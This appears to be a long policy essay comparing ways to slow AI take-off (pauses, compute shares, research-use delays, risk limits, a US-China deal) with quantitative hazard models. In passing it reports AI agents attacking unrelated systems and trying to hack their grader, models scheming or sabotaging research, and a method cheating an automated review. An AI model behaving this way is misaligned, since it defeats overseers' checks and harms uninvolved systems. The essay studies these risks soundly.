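A pause before take-off makes take-off faster. Developers start it seven months late, but with more than twice the compute they would have had at the start without a pause, and they finish in 14 months instead of 18. A pause during take-off leaves more time between AI that matches human researchers and superintelligence, although AI makes no progress for a year of that time. The later pause also speeds up less of take-off, because less of it remains, so less time is lost.

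The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also finds that starting a slowdown early mostly adds time before the Automated Coder and adds less time to take-off itself. Its forecasters, whose median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030, are confident that a government should slow AI aggressively once companies roughly reach that milestone. They disagree about slowing aggressively today: some think it would clearly be good, and others think it would make little difference or help slightly.

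Waiting for the best moment is risky too. A government might change its mind before then, or AI might pass the milestone while people are still arguing about whether it has. Officials and auditors also need practice. The forecasters therefore all want a moderate trial of pacing now, though they disagree about aggressive measures. They think aggressive pacing should start immediately if the Automated Coder is very near.

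Gloor also argues for slowing early because algorithms keep improving even when a government limits training compute, so nobody can hold AI just short of the danger point for long. Slowing too early might waste some effort, but waiting too long could be an irreversible mistake.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the AI Futures Project's team, warns that a premature or badly run slowdown could do more harm than good. It could use up political support and a country's lead over its rivals while chips accumulated. The author still considers full speed more dangerous, and puts the chance of a great future at 50% with a crude ten-year slowdown and 20% with none. These figures are personal judgements.

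### How to prevent a jump

The simplest remedy is to lift the limit gradually. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling on training compute that rises in steps, or safety tests for large training runs, instead of a ceiling that disappears on a set date. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* also raised the possibility that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. OpenAI also wanted to release successively more powerful models so that people could adjust to each.

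A gradual release works only while somebody enforces it, and a long international deal may not survive. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites an estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly within ten years. This is a serious problem for *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US-China agreement to slow down, because the plan lets the world's stock of AI chips keep growing. Its supporters want the extra chips so that developers can use safer methods that need more compute.

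Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates how long take-off would last if the deal collapsed. Compute would grow about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes take-off about five times as fast. At that rate, a take-off that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If each tenfold increase instead made take-off about three times as fast (an elasticity of 0.5), it would last about five weeks in 2033 and four days in 2040.

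These figures are probably too extreme. A commenter on *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that some research steps take time however many chips a developer has. If an experiment takes a week, more chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they still have to wait a week to learn from any of them. Even so, a take-off that shrank from a year to two or three months would leave governments very little time to act.

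Forethought would prefer to limit chips first. Governments would ban new AI computing capacity and new chip factories, and capabilities would rise slowly through better software. If this proved a mistake, governments could allow more chips later. Persuading anyone to destroy existing chips would be much harder.

Limiting chips has its own drawbacks. Secret projects can steal software more easily than chips. Developers short of compute might also turn to efficient models whose reasoning people can't read. Fewer new chips would make AI services scarcer and more expensive, which gives up part of the economic advantage of slowing research alone.

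The AI Futures Project proposes letting the chips accumulate but ensuring that they can't be used after the deal ends. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Kokotajlo explains how the United States and China could each destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement. New chips could also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The United States could build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, while China built its own in Canada.

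If the deal collapsed, each country could seize the other's new data centres without attacking its home territory. Kokotajlo expects the owners to destroy their own chips before the rival could take them. Both countries would keep a reserve that roughly preserved the pre-deal balance of computing power, so a new race would start about where the old one stopped.

Forethought doubts that this would work. A country would have to detect cheating and destroy the cheat's chips almost at once, because a delay of a few days could be too long. It might decide not to destroy them at all, because it would expect to lose its own data centres in return. The fear of retaliation that makes nuclear deterrence work would therefore protect the cheat. The country would also have to destroy the new chip factories and robots, which by then might make up most of the economy, or the cheat could soon replace what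 it had lost.

The threat would become less believable as countries came to depend on what they had promised to destroy. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, but this safeguard against AI takeover would itself give AI control over military force.

A shorter slowdown in one country would avoid most of this difficulty. The AI Futures Project thinks destroying compute matters less in that case, partly because the United States could slow down alone for only about a year before China caught up. At the rate in the worked example, research compute would grow fourfold in that year, compared with a hundredfold in the first three years of *Plan A*. Regulators could release a fourfold increase in stages over the following year without destroying any chips.

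## Which kinds of slowdown would lengthen take-off at the least economic cost?

The cheapest way to lengthen take-off is probably to limit the compute that companies use to improve their models, but not the compute they use to serve customers. The main loss would be that better models arrive later.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes four ways the US government could slow AI development: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a delay before companies may use new models in their own research, and a limit on risk. The group would start with the simplest and move on to rules that work better but are harder to run. It developed the proposals in about a week and calls them tentative.

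### A temporary pause

The government could order frontier companies to spend all their compute on outside customers. Auditors would only have to check that no chips were being used for anything else, so the rule would need little preparation. If customers had been getting 45% of a company's compute, they could now get 2.2 times as much, and prices would probably fall.

A company could prepare by generating training data before the pause, and its engineers could still find cheaper ways to run existing models. But the company would have no chips to train a new model. Safety researchers would have none either unless the government exempted them, in which case auditors would have to judge what counts as safety research.

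In the earlier example, a one-year pause at the start of take-off delayed its end by only five months, because chips kept accumulating during the pause. The AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap while officials set up one of the other rules.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The second option would require a company to devote, for example, at least 70% of its compute to customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes, leaving 5% for capability research. Some safety research also makes models more capable. The forecasters assume this has the same effect as spending another 5% of compute on capability research, which brings the effective share to 10%.

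Suppose the company previously spent 50% on capability research, 45% on customers and 5% on safety. Its effective research compute falls to a fifth. With a research elasticity of 0.5, research then goes at 45% of its former speed, and an 18-month take-off would last 40 months if that were the whole story. In the earlier example, however, total compute doubles every six months, which gradually makes up for the cut. If research keeps a fraction s of its former compute, take-off lasts T years, where

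2^T = 1 + (2^1.5 − 1) / s^0.5

With s at 0.2, take-off lasts about 28 months. Its length depends little on the elasticity, ranging from 25 months at an elasticity of 0.3 to 30 months at 0.7. It depends much more on what companies do with the compute they set aside for safety.

| Use of the 25% safety share | Effective research share | Length of take-off |
|---|---|---|
| None of it improves capabilities | 5% | 33 months |
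| A fifth of it improves capabilities | 10% | 28 months |
| All of it is capability research in disguise | 30% | 21 months |
| No rule at all | 50% | 18 months |

A percentage limit also weakens as the company buys more chips. After 14 months, the company's effective research compute is back to its original level. If the government instead froze research compute at the reduced amount, take-off would last almost six years, and nearly all the new chips could serve customers. But if the rule ever failed, more chips could suddenly be switched to research than under a percentage limit.

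Customers get 56% more compute from the first day, but their models fall steadily further behind. By month 18, when a company at full speed would have reached superintelligence, customers would have the models that company would have built by month 10. Whether they are better off depends on how fast AI would otherwise improve. If software efficiency triples every year, as it has recently, 56% more compute makes up for models that are about five months behind. Customers would be that far behind after ten months, and until then they might gain from the rule. If software improved ten times as fast, they would be worse off after about a month. Extra compute also doesn't help with a job that the older model can't do at all.

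The economic cost is therefore larger in a real take-off, as with other slowdowns, but customers keep more of the benefits than they would if all AI activity shrank.

Companies would have several ways to cheat. For example, a company could sell an outside firm access to its model, have the firm generate training data with it, and buy the data back. The compute would count as serving customers even though it was used for research. The AI Futures Project would therefore ban companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on what customers do with their models.

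The forecasters would make companies publish the code and results of research done with the safety share of compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of the safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to frontier models. The forecasters suggest starting with a share of about 5%, low enough that little harm follows if companies use all of it for capabilities, and raising it once the publication rules work.

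*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a newer proposal from the same group, describes how auditors could check the shares. A company would log every job on its chips, with the user, chip type and hours. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs, counting any that improve capabilities as capability research even if they also improve safety. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) similarly lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could verify now or soon.

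In Larsen and Dean's example, capability research falls from 64% of compute to 19%, and customers' share rises from 19% to 51%. If the elasticity of research speed with respect to compute is 0.5, research would slow by a little under half, while customers would get 2.7 times as much compute. They estimate that a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

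### A delay before new models can do AI research

The third option targets the feedback loop directly. Companies could sell a new model immediately but would have to wait, perhaps nine months, before using it to help build the next one. This option is economically attractive because customers would get the newest models before the companies' own researchers did.

To see how such a delay works, suppose a company with a fixed amount of compute needs six months to build its next model, and each model doubles the speed of research as soon as researchers are allowed to use it. Until then, they use the older models.

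| Wait before research use | Time to build five models | Time to build the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 months | 11 days |
| 14 days | 12.5 months | 18 days |
| 75 days | 15.7 months | 5 weeks |
| 9 months | 21.8 months | 10 weeks |

The delay has no effect on the first model and makes the fifth take six times as long. It would also add little time if the feedback loop turned out to be weak. If each model raised research speed by only 10%, five models would take 25 months without a delay and 28 months with a nine-month delay. People who doubt that a fast take-off is possible therefore have less reason to oppose this rule than to oppose the others.

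The AI Futures Project found a similar pattern in its modelling. A nine-month delay allows faster progress than minimum compute shares do at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where the forecasters think extra time is most valuable. The delay also postpones when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims.

Auditors would have to examine what models do inside the company and decide what counts as AI research, which is harder than counting chip-hours. If the rule exempted safety work, staff could describe ordinary research as safety work. A company might also retrain an old model with new methods and argue that it was still the same one, so the rule would have to say how much a model may change before the clock restarts.

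### A limit on assessed risk

The last option is for the government to cap each company's risk of causing a catastrophe over the coming period, as estimated by independent assessors with the same access as employees. A company could move quickly while its safety case was good, but would have to slow down or add safeguards when it wasn't. In principle this option has the lowest economic cost, because companies wouldn't have to give up safe progress.

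The forecasters suppose, for illustration, that a full-speed take-off of 18 months carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that this rule reduces it to about 40%. With three frontier companies, they translate that into a risk limit of roughly 1% a month for each. By comparison, American regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

Under a monthly limit, however, the total risk still grows with the length of take-off. If the risks are independent, three companies that each run a 1% risk a month have a combined risk of 42% over 18 months and 60% over 30 months. Assessors would have to tighten the limit if take-off lasted longer. Otherwise, a company could comply every month and still increase the total risk by going slowly.

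The larger problem is that nobody can yet measure the risk this precisely. METR's existing reports on frontier companies, for example, give no numerical estimates. With such vague assessments, companies would press assessors for favourable judgements, and a government could punish a company it disliked. Breaches of a compute limit are easier to prove. A limit on compute or on the use of new models therefore looks like the better first step, even though a well-run limit on risk would waste less progress.

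### Amodei's proposals

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a three-step plan that combines several of these ideas. First, companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify the other's actions.

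Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties, and that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. Karpf points out that Amodei's concern was not great enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market flotation.

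The November sequel partly answers that criticism by asking for a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises what each would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- They would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, instead of waiting until its release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and could block both releases and internal training.
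- Evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Once models reached certain capability thresholds, companies could not train or deploy them without matching progress in safety and security.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the example above, a 14-day wait adds about a month to the time needed for five models, and a 75-day wait adds four months. The shorter wait is useful mainly as a trial, and Amodei calls it an experiment and may lengthen it.

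Anthropic also postponed the main phase of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work, including some of its senior capability researchers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. Waiting to use a model in research takes nothing from customers. A pause on releases keeps new models from them, and it slows take-off only if the company's researchers have to wait too.

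Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception outside Anthropic as chilly. One difficulty is that a law written by a leading company may favor that company. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the calls for pacing may be sincere, but argues that the leading developers would also benefit commercially from time to work off the overhangs created by rapid model progress. A commercial motive is a reason for someone else to write the details of the policy, though it doesn't make the policy wrong.

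### A ten-year delay

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is far more ambitious. It describes a scenario, offered as a recommendation rather than a prediction, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The two governments first locate nearly all the world's AI chips and move them to data centres that both can inspect. Companies keep training and selling models under a capability ceiling, which the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at AI that matches the best human experts, and use millions of copies to work on making superintelligence safe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners don't want to wait much longer because a treaty may collapse and a project with hidden chips might produce its own intelligence explosion after a little over a decade.

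The plan's supporters say it would not feel like a slowdown. 80,000 Hours reports that in the scenario the economy grows about 85% a year by 2032–33, after which the countries limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8% of Americans have jobs. Everyone else lives well on a citizens' dividend, which rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035.

In the plan's economic model, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of 70% a year. At 15% a year, close to the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the economy would grow only about fourfold in a decade. The claim that a ten-year delay has almost no economic cost therefore depends on AI at the level of human experts producing far faster growth than most economists consider likely.

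In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026), a commentator who favours rapid growth, finds the economic argument weak even if the technology develops as the planners expect. That doubt is reasonable, since expert-level AI would still have to build factories, power stations and robots before it could multiply physical output. But a smaller growth gain from AI would not necessarily make the plan expensive. If better AI raised growth only from 2.5% to 3.5%, losing that gain for ten years would leave the economy about 9% smaller. The loss under the plan would be smaller, because AI would keep improving for much of the decade.

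The politics may be a greater weakness. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thought a frightened American government might take over the AI companies, a possibility missing from the scenario. The plan also focuses on rivalry between the United States and China, although disputes within each country over jobs and political power could decide what its leaders do. Under the plan, people give AI final control of matters such as nuclear weapons around 2040, about two years after alignment becomes a mature science. Voters would have very little time to understand that change, let alone agree to it.

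The planners put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo thinks it would still carry a 15% risk of total catastrophe. Plan A's treatment of inspections and capability ceilings could help negotiators even if its dates and growth figures are badly wrong.

### Prepare now and limit later?

Some people who take the risks seriously would rather not restrict research yet. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that promotes innovation, proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research would be dangerous and at what level. A company that crossed the threshold would have incentives to move staff and compute towards serving customers, developing new applications and safety research. Until then, progress could continue at full speed.

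IFP wants early measures to be worth having even if automated research proves harmless. It also wants them to avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, putting careful companies at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that a later government could easily misuse. Its 23 recommendations include at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, incident-reporting rules, better protection against model theft, and a data centre built to show that outsiders can verify what its chips are doing.

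These measures would cost very little compared with the growth at stake, and most of the limits described above would need them anyway. Their weakness is the trigger, because IFP doesn't say where the thresholds should be. Anthropic has already announced that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research. If officials wait until progress is visibly accelerating to debate the thresholds, they may set them too late.

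IFP's recommendations for more electricity and data centres in the United States could work against the other recommendations. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling research compute makes research 41% faster, so building them would shorten take-off unless a limit directed the new chips away from research. The AI Futures Project suggests a trial now, with 5–20% of compute reserved for published safety research. This would give officials practice at enforcing such a limit before much depended on it.

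### Could pacing help companies adopt AI?

Rao suggests that smoother progress is faster in the end. This seems most plausible for adoption, because companies may hesitate to rebuild their operations around a model that will soon be out of date.

Suppose fitting an AI model into a company's operations costs as much as the model saves in nine months. If a new model makes that work obsolete every six months, the company loses money each time and would do better to wait. If models last 18 months, it nets nine months of savings from each. Slower progress could therefore increase adoption and growth, at least for a while.

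The example assumes that the company has to rebuild its system for every new model. Often it can swap a new model into the existing system in an afternoon, and a better model may make the system easier to build. Nobody seems to have measured which case is more common, so slower progress might add to growth, but policymakers shouldn't count on it.

The adoption argument also concerns how often companies release models, while take-off depends on what they do internally. A developer could give its customers 18 months of stability while using its newest models for research. Customers might then get the benefit Rao has in mind without take-off taking any longer. Lengthening take-off would still require limiting the research itself.

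## Would extra time make take-off safer?

Extra time would make take-off safer if people used it to learn how to control stronger AI. In the most detailed model of the question, a well-used one-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if safety research is productive, but slightly raises the risk if the research achieves nothing. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is.

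### What would researchers do with the time?

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that slowing AI made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because nobody had a good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently on their own and were not capable of much deception or cheating, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them.

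Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei's main example is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading their work. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet. He thinks an extra year or two of alignment research, which aims to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. The public would also have more time to decide how to use AI.

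He is right that researchers have better opportunities to learn now. They can catch a model cheating, change its training and see whether it stops. But superintelligence could differ from today's models as much as today's models differ from those of 2023, and then much of what researchers learn now would be of little use.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks very small. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks researchers need many more years, even with AI's help, before they can be confident of aligning superintelligence. Neither Amodei nor Lifland has a measurement that would settle the question.

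*On Restraining AI Development for the Sake of Safety* argues more narrowly that in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower everyone unless alignment research gets more time. A short slowdown would make no difference if alignment is easy enough for companies to manage at full speed, and one or two extra years would not be enough if it takes twenty. Even in the hard case, a short slowdown could help if it showed governments how hard the problem is and persuaded them to extend it.

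The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei wants to slow down, and Häggström wants to stop the car. Slowing down helps only if the driver can see the edge at least a few metres ahead, so the safety benefit of slowing AI development depends on whether there will be clear warnings before anyone loses control of it.

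Amodei's specific proposals would also gain much less time than his argument calls for. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies use new models in research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if the company kept to it throughout take-off. Postponing a training run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, gains only two or three days, because other research continues. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) doubts that Anthropic could gain much by pausing alone later on, since it will probably have less than a month's lead to use for alignment research.

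### How much does AI speed up safety research?

AI might do much of the safety research. If it speeds up safety research as much as capability research, safety could keep pace even in a fast take-off.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports the most direct test so far. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 each worked on one fault, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). An agent searched the literature, proposed a remedy, trained a model with it for about 30 minutes on one chip, checked the results on safety tests and tried again. The best remedies beat the ideas of 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety and could each spend up to eight hours on the task. Anthropic reports that the best method also worked on a model 4.5 times larger and in a separate audit with longer conversations.

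The comparison favours the agents, because they could improve their ideas over many rounds while the people had to submit theirs without testing them. Existing tests can also detect the faults involved. A model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards would be much harder to work on, because neither people nor agents could tell whether a fix had worked. The paper also describes a form of cheating in which a method secretly uses test data but still passes the automated review.

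Other evidence from this year is more modest. In January, *i underestimated safety research speedups from safe ai* gave a rough guess that 6 to 12 months of better tools might make safety research 1.5 to 2 times as fast as it had been a year earlier. The safety researcher who wrote it had expected a larger speedup before moving from toy models to real ones, where experiments took longer and the results were harder to interpret. This is one person's impression from before most of this year's acceleration.

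*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, also from January, forecasts that most kinds of capability research will become ten times as fast before safety research does. Its reasons are that capability researchers get clearer feedback on whether an idea works, and that they depend more on engineering and less on new insights. The author spent about a week on the forecast and warns readers not to put much weight on it, but the reasons are plausible.

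Suppose AI makes capability research ten times as fast and safety research twice as fast. Companies then make a year's worth of capability progress in about five weeks, while safety researchers get ten weeks' worth of work done in the same time. To restore the old balance, companies would have to run capability research at a fifth of its possible speed. A slowdown would therefore be useful even if AI helped safety research a lot, as long as it helped capability research more.

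Handing safety research over to AI also brings risks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a programme in which each generation of AI works with human researchers to find out how to align the next. At every stage they estimate the probability that the new model is scheming (pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others). The programme works only if the first model isn't scheming and each new model is only slightly more capable than the last. If each of six generations had a 95% chance of not scheming, the chance that none of them was scheming would be 74%. A slower take-off would give people more time to check each generation and let them increase capability in smaller steps.

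### Two kinds of danger

The speed-ups above measure how quickly researchers finish tasks, not how much safer the world becomes as a result, which is what matters for a slowdown. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, examines how much depends on the size of that safety gain.

Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between two kinds of danger. State hazard is the danger of continuing to run a model, even if nobody makes it stronger. It builds up over time because the model gets more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is the danger of creating a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far AI advances, however long the advance takes.

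Hazards add up over time. In an example from *Agreements Have a Clock*, a hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives an 11% chance of catastrophe. In general, a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H).

On this accounting, slowing down by itself raises the chance of catastrophe. Suppose an 18-month take-off has a state hazard of 0.02 a month, or 0.36 in all, and a total step hazard of 0.36. The sum is 0.72, which gives a 51% chance of catastrophe. At half speed, take-off lasts 36 months, so the state hazard doubles to 0.72 while the step hazard stays the same. The total rises to 1.08 and the chance of catastrophe to 66%. To cancel the increase, safety researchers would have to use the extra time to remove a third of the total hazard.

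The safety case for slowing would be stronger if a hurried advance were more dangerous than a careful one of the same size. That seems likely, because companies in a hurry do less testing. Slowing would then directly reduce the danger of each advance (the step hazard). But if neither the testing nor the research improves, a slower take-off only exposes people to dangerous models for longer.

### How Gan's model works

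Gan combines the two hazards in one equation:

danger per month = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

S stands for safety knowledge, and every increase of 0.69 in S halves the danger. It grows each month by

0.086 × a × [0.5 + 0.5 × (safety share ÷ 5%)^0.5]

The safety share is the percentage of compute that goes to safety research, and *a* is the productivity of that research, which is assumed to be 1 in the central case. At a safety share of 5%, the expression in square brackets equals 1, and a month of research removes 8.3% of the danger from every later model. If all compute goes to safety, the expression rises only to 2.74, so twenty times the compute produces less than three times the knowledge. Companies also learn some things without dedicated compute, such as by watching the models their customers use.

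Capability follows the research-speed equation. Compute doubles every six months, and AI's help makes research ten times as fast by the end of take-off, which lasts 18 months at full speed. In the main scenario, stronger AI doesn't make safety research more productive. Progress is slow at first and very fast at the end, so three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months.

These figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data. Gan starts from the forecasters' illustration described earlier, in which a limit on assessed risk cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of take-off, with the usual safety research and no growth in compute, would have the same effect as that limit, and works backwards from the 40% to get the 8.3% a month.

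The model therefore assumes that a year of safety research is very valuable. It is useful for comparing ways to spend the year, but it isn't evidence that the year would help.

### Learn first, then advance

Gan asks whether a government could promise both that the combined danger from three frontier companies will never exceed about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% each, and that no level of capability will be delayed by more than a year. A longer delay might let a rival take the lead.

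Both promises are possible only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. At the central productivity Gan assumes, with all compute going to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed and 12 of delay. If research were less than 0.57 times as productive, even 30 months would be too short. A month of ordinary safety research must therefore remove at least 4.8% of later danger. This is a minimum because it assumes no compute is used to develop AI.

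Under Gan's policy for keeping both promises, companies stop improving their models for a year and put all their compute into safety research. Compute quadruples during that year, so the capability research that would have taken half of their compute without the pause afterwards takes only an eighth. AI then advances exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year later, and the other seven-eighths of the compute goes to safety research.

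This works if a month of ordinary research removes at least 5.8% of later danger, which is 0.69 times the productivity in the central assumption. At that minimum, the year of learning makes every later model seven times safer. Including what researchers learn during the advance, the final model is 114 times safer than it would be with no safety knowledge. The risk of catastrophe is then 8%, compared with about 88% for a full-speed take-off at the same productivity. Gan compares the 8% with 75%, which is the full-speed risk at the central productivity.

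The last and most dangerous months pass as quickly as they would without the policy, so all the benefit comes from what researchers have learned by the time those months begin.

The policy would leave customers with no AI services for 30 months, and they would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years. That loss looks small only because AI is so much better and more plentiful in the later years that those years make up most of the five-year total. If take-off would last 36 months at full speed, customers would lose 43%.

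It would also leave AI companies with almost no income for two and a half years while their compute grew 32-fold. In the model, compute keeps growing whatever happens, but investors would be unlikely to keep paying for it. Cutting off every customer would damage the economy far more than the research limits discussed earlier.

The table compares Gan's policy with milder versions. In the last row, companies pause for a year but keep serving customers and move only their capability research compute to safety. When they resume, their spare compute goes to customers.

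| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Risk at central productivity | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Doesn't keep them | 75% | None | None |
| A year of learning, then all spare compute to safety | 0.69 | 2% | All | 13% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of compute to safety | 1.0 | 8% | About half | 4.1% |
| A year of learning, then 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |
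| A year's pause with customers served, then 5% to safety | 1.25 | 15% | 36% | 3.6% |

The last policy looks the most realistic. It would break the monthly limit near the end of take-off, but it removes most of the risk and never leaves customers without AI. The 36% loss is relative to what customers would have had at full speed. They would keep what they had when the pause began and get more as compute grew.

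### What if safety research is less productive?

The next table shows what the results of the one-year pause in which customers are still served would be if safety research were less productive. The risk at full speed is 75% in every row.

| Later danger removed by a month of ordinary safety research | Risk with the pause |
|---|---|
| 8.3% (central assumption) | 15% |
| 4.2% | 38% |
| 2.1% | 56% |
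| None | 76% |

The pause is still well worth having if research is only a quarter as productive as in the central case. It does harm only if research achieves almost nothing, and even then the harm is small.

A more serious worry is that safety knowledge may go out of date. If half of it became useless between the start and end of take-off, learning first would need a productivity of 1.07, rather than 0.69, to keep both promises. This is Amodei's problem with the bacteria again. It is encouraging that the automated researchers' best method carried over to a model 4.5 times larger, but that is a small step compared with the whole of take-off.

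Another assumption in the model is that every month of research removes the same fraction of the remaining danger. Real research can get stuck for years and then advance suddenly. If alignment requires an insight that nobody has had yet, a year's pause might reduce the danger very little, even if researchers published many papers.

### What if the risk is lower to begin with?

Many people would put the risk far below 75%. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers have been 5% to 10%. Gan therefore repeated the calculation with risks of 25%, 10% and 5% under full-speed development.

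The government still needs a productivity of 0.57 for any policy and 0.69 for learning first, because Gan lowers the monthly limit along with the risk, from 4.9% to 1.0%, 0.4% and 0.2%. But the benefit depends on the initial risk. If the whole danger shrinks in proportion, learning first reduces a 25% risk to about 1.7%, a 10% risk to 0.6% and a 5% risk to 0.3%.

The loss is 13% of five-year services whatever the starting risk. Someone who starts from a 5% risk would therefore accept the same loss to avoid less than five percentage points of risk, instead of 67. That may still be worth it if the catastrophe is bad enough, but people who expect a low risk have good reason to prefer a policy that gives up less.

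### Is it better to pause early or late?

In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a year-long pause is at the start of take-off. What researchers learn then makes every later model safer, and the models in use while they learn are still fairly safe. A late pause would leave a dangerous model in use while companies waited, and new knowledge would prevent less harm because less of the danger would lie ahead. With the usual amount of safety research, an extra month of waiting does more harm than good from about month 16.

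The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would rather slow down late, because going too fast is more dangerous then and smarter AI can help with alignment. Bostrom has also suggested that stronger models could make a later pause more valuable.

Gan tested this by letting safety research become three times as productive over the course of take-off. The start was still the best time to pause. The best date moved to month 9 only when half of the early knowledge also became useless. Even then, pausing at month 9 left a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately. So a government that paused at the start would face only slightly more risk if a later date turned out to be better.

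However, a monthly limit on danger can rule out an early pause. With the same two assumptions and a limit of 15% a month, a year's pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause wouldn't produce enough lasting knowledge to protect the final models, and a later one would start after the danger had passed the limit.

Gan's model leaves out an option that would make late pauses more attractive. A company could stop using its most dangerous model and do safety research with an older one, so waiting would involve much less state hazard. If a company catches a model acting against it, the AI Futures Project similarly recommends withdrawing the model and waiting until there are good safeguards.

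"Early" in this model means when AI first automates software engineering. The results therefore don't apply to a pause before that point, when AI systems are safer but researchers can learn less from them.

### Which rules make the best use of a year?

Gan also compares simpler rules that a government might impose. All but one delay AI by a year. The last column shows how the results vary across ten sets of assumptions about how productive safety research is, how long its findings stay useful and whether danger continues after take-off.

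| Rule | Fall in risk from 75%, in percentage points | Range across ten sets of assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 | 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 55 | 21 to 68 |
| More compute for safety, taken from customers, with no delay | 29 | 7 to 44 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12 | 6 to 17 |
| Monthly limit on danger | 11 | −24 to 74 |
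| Wait before new models may do AI research | 7 | −12 to 36 |

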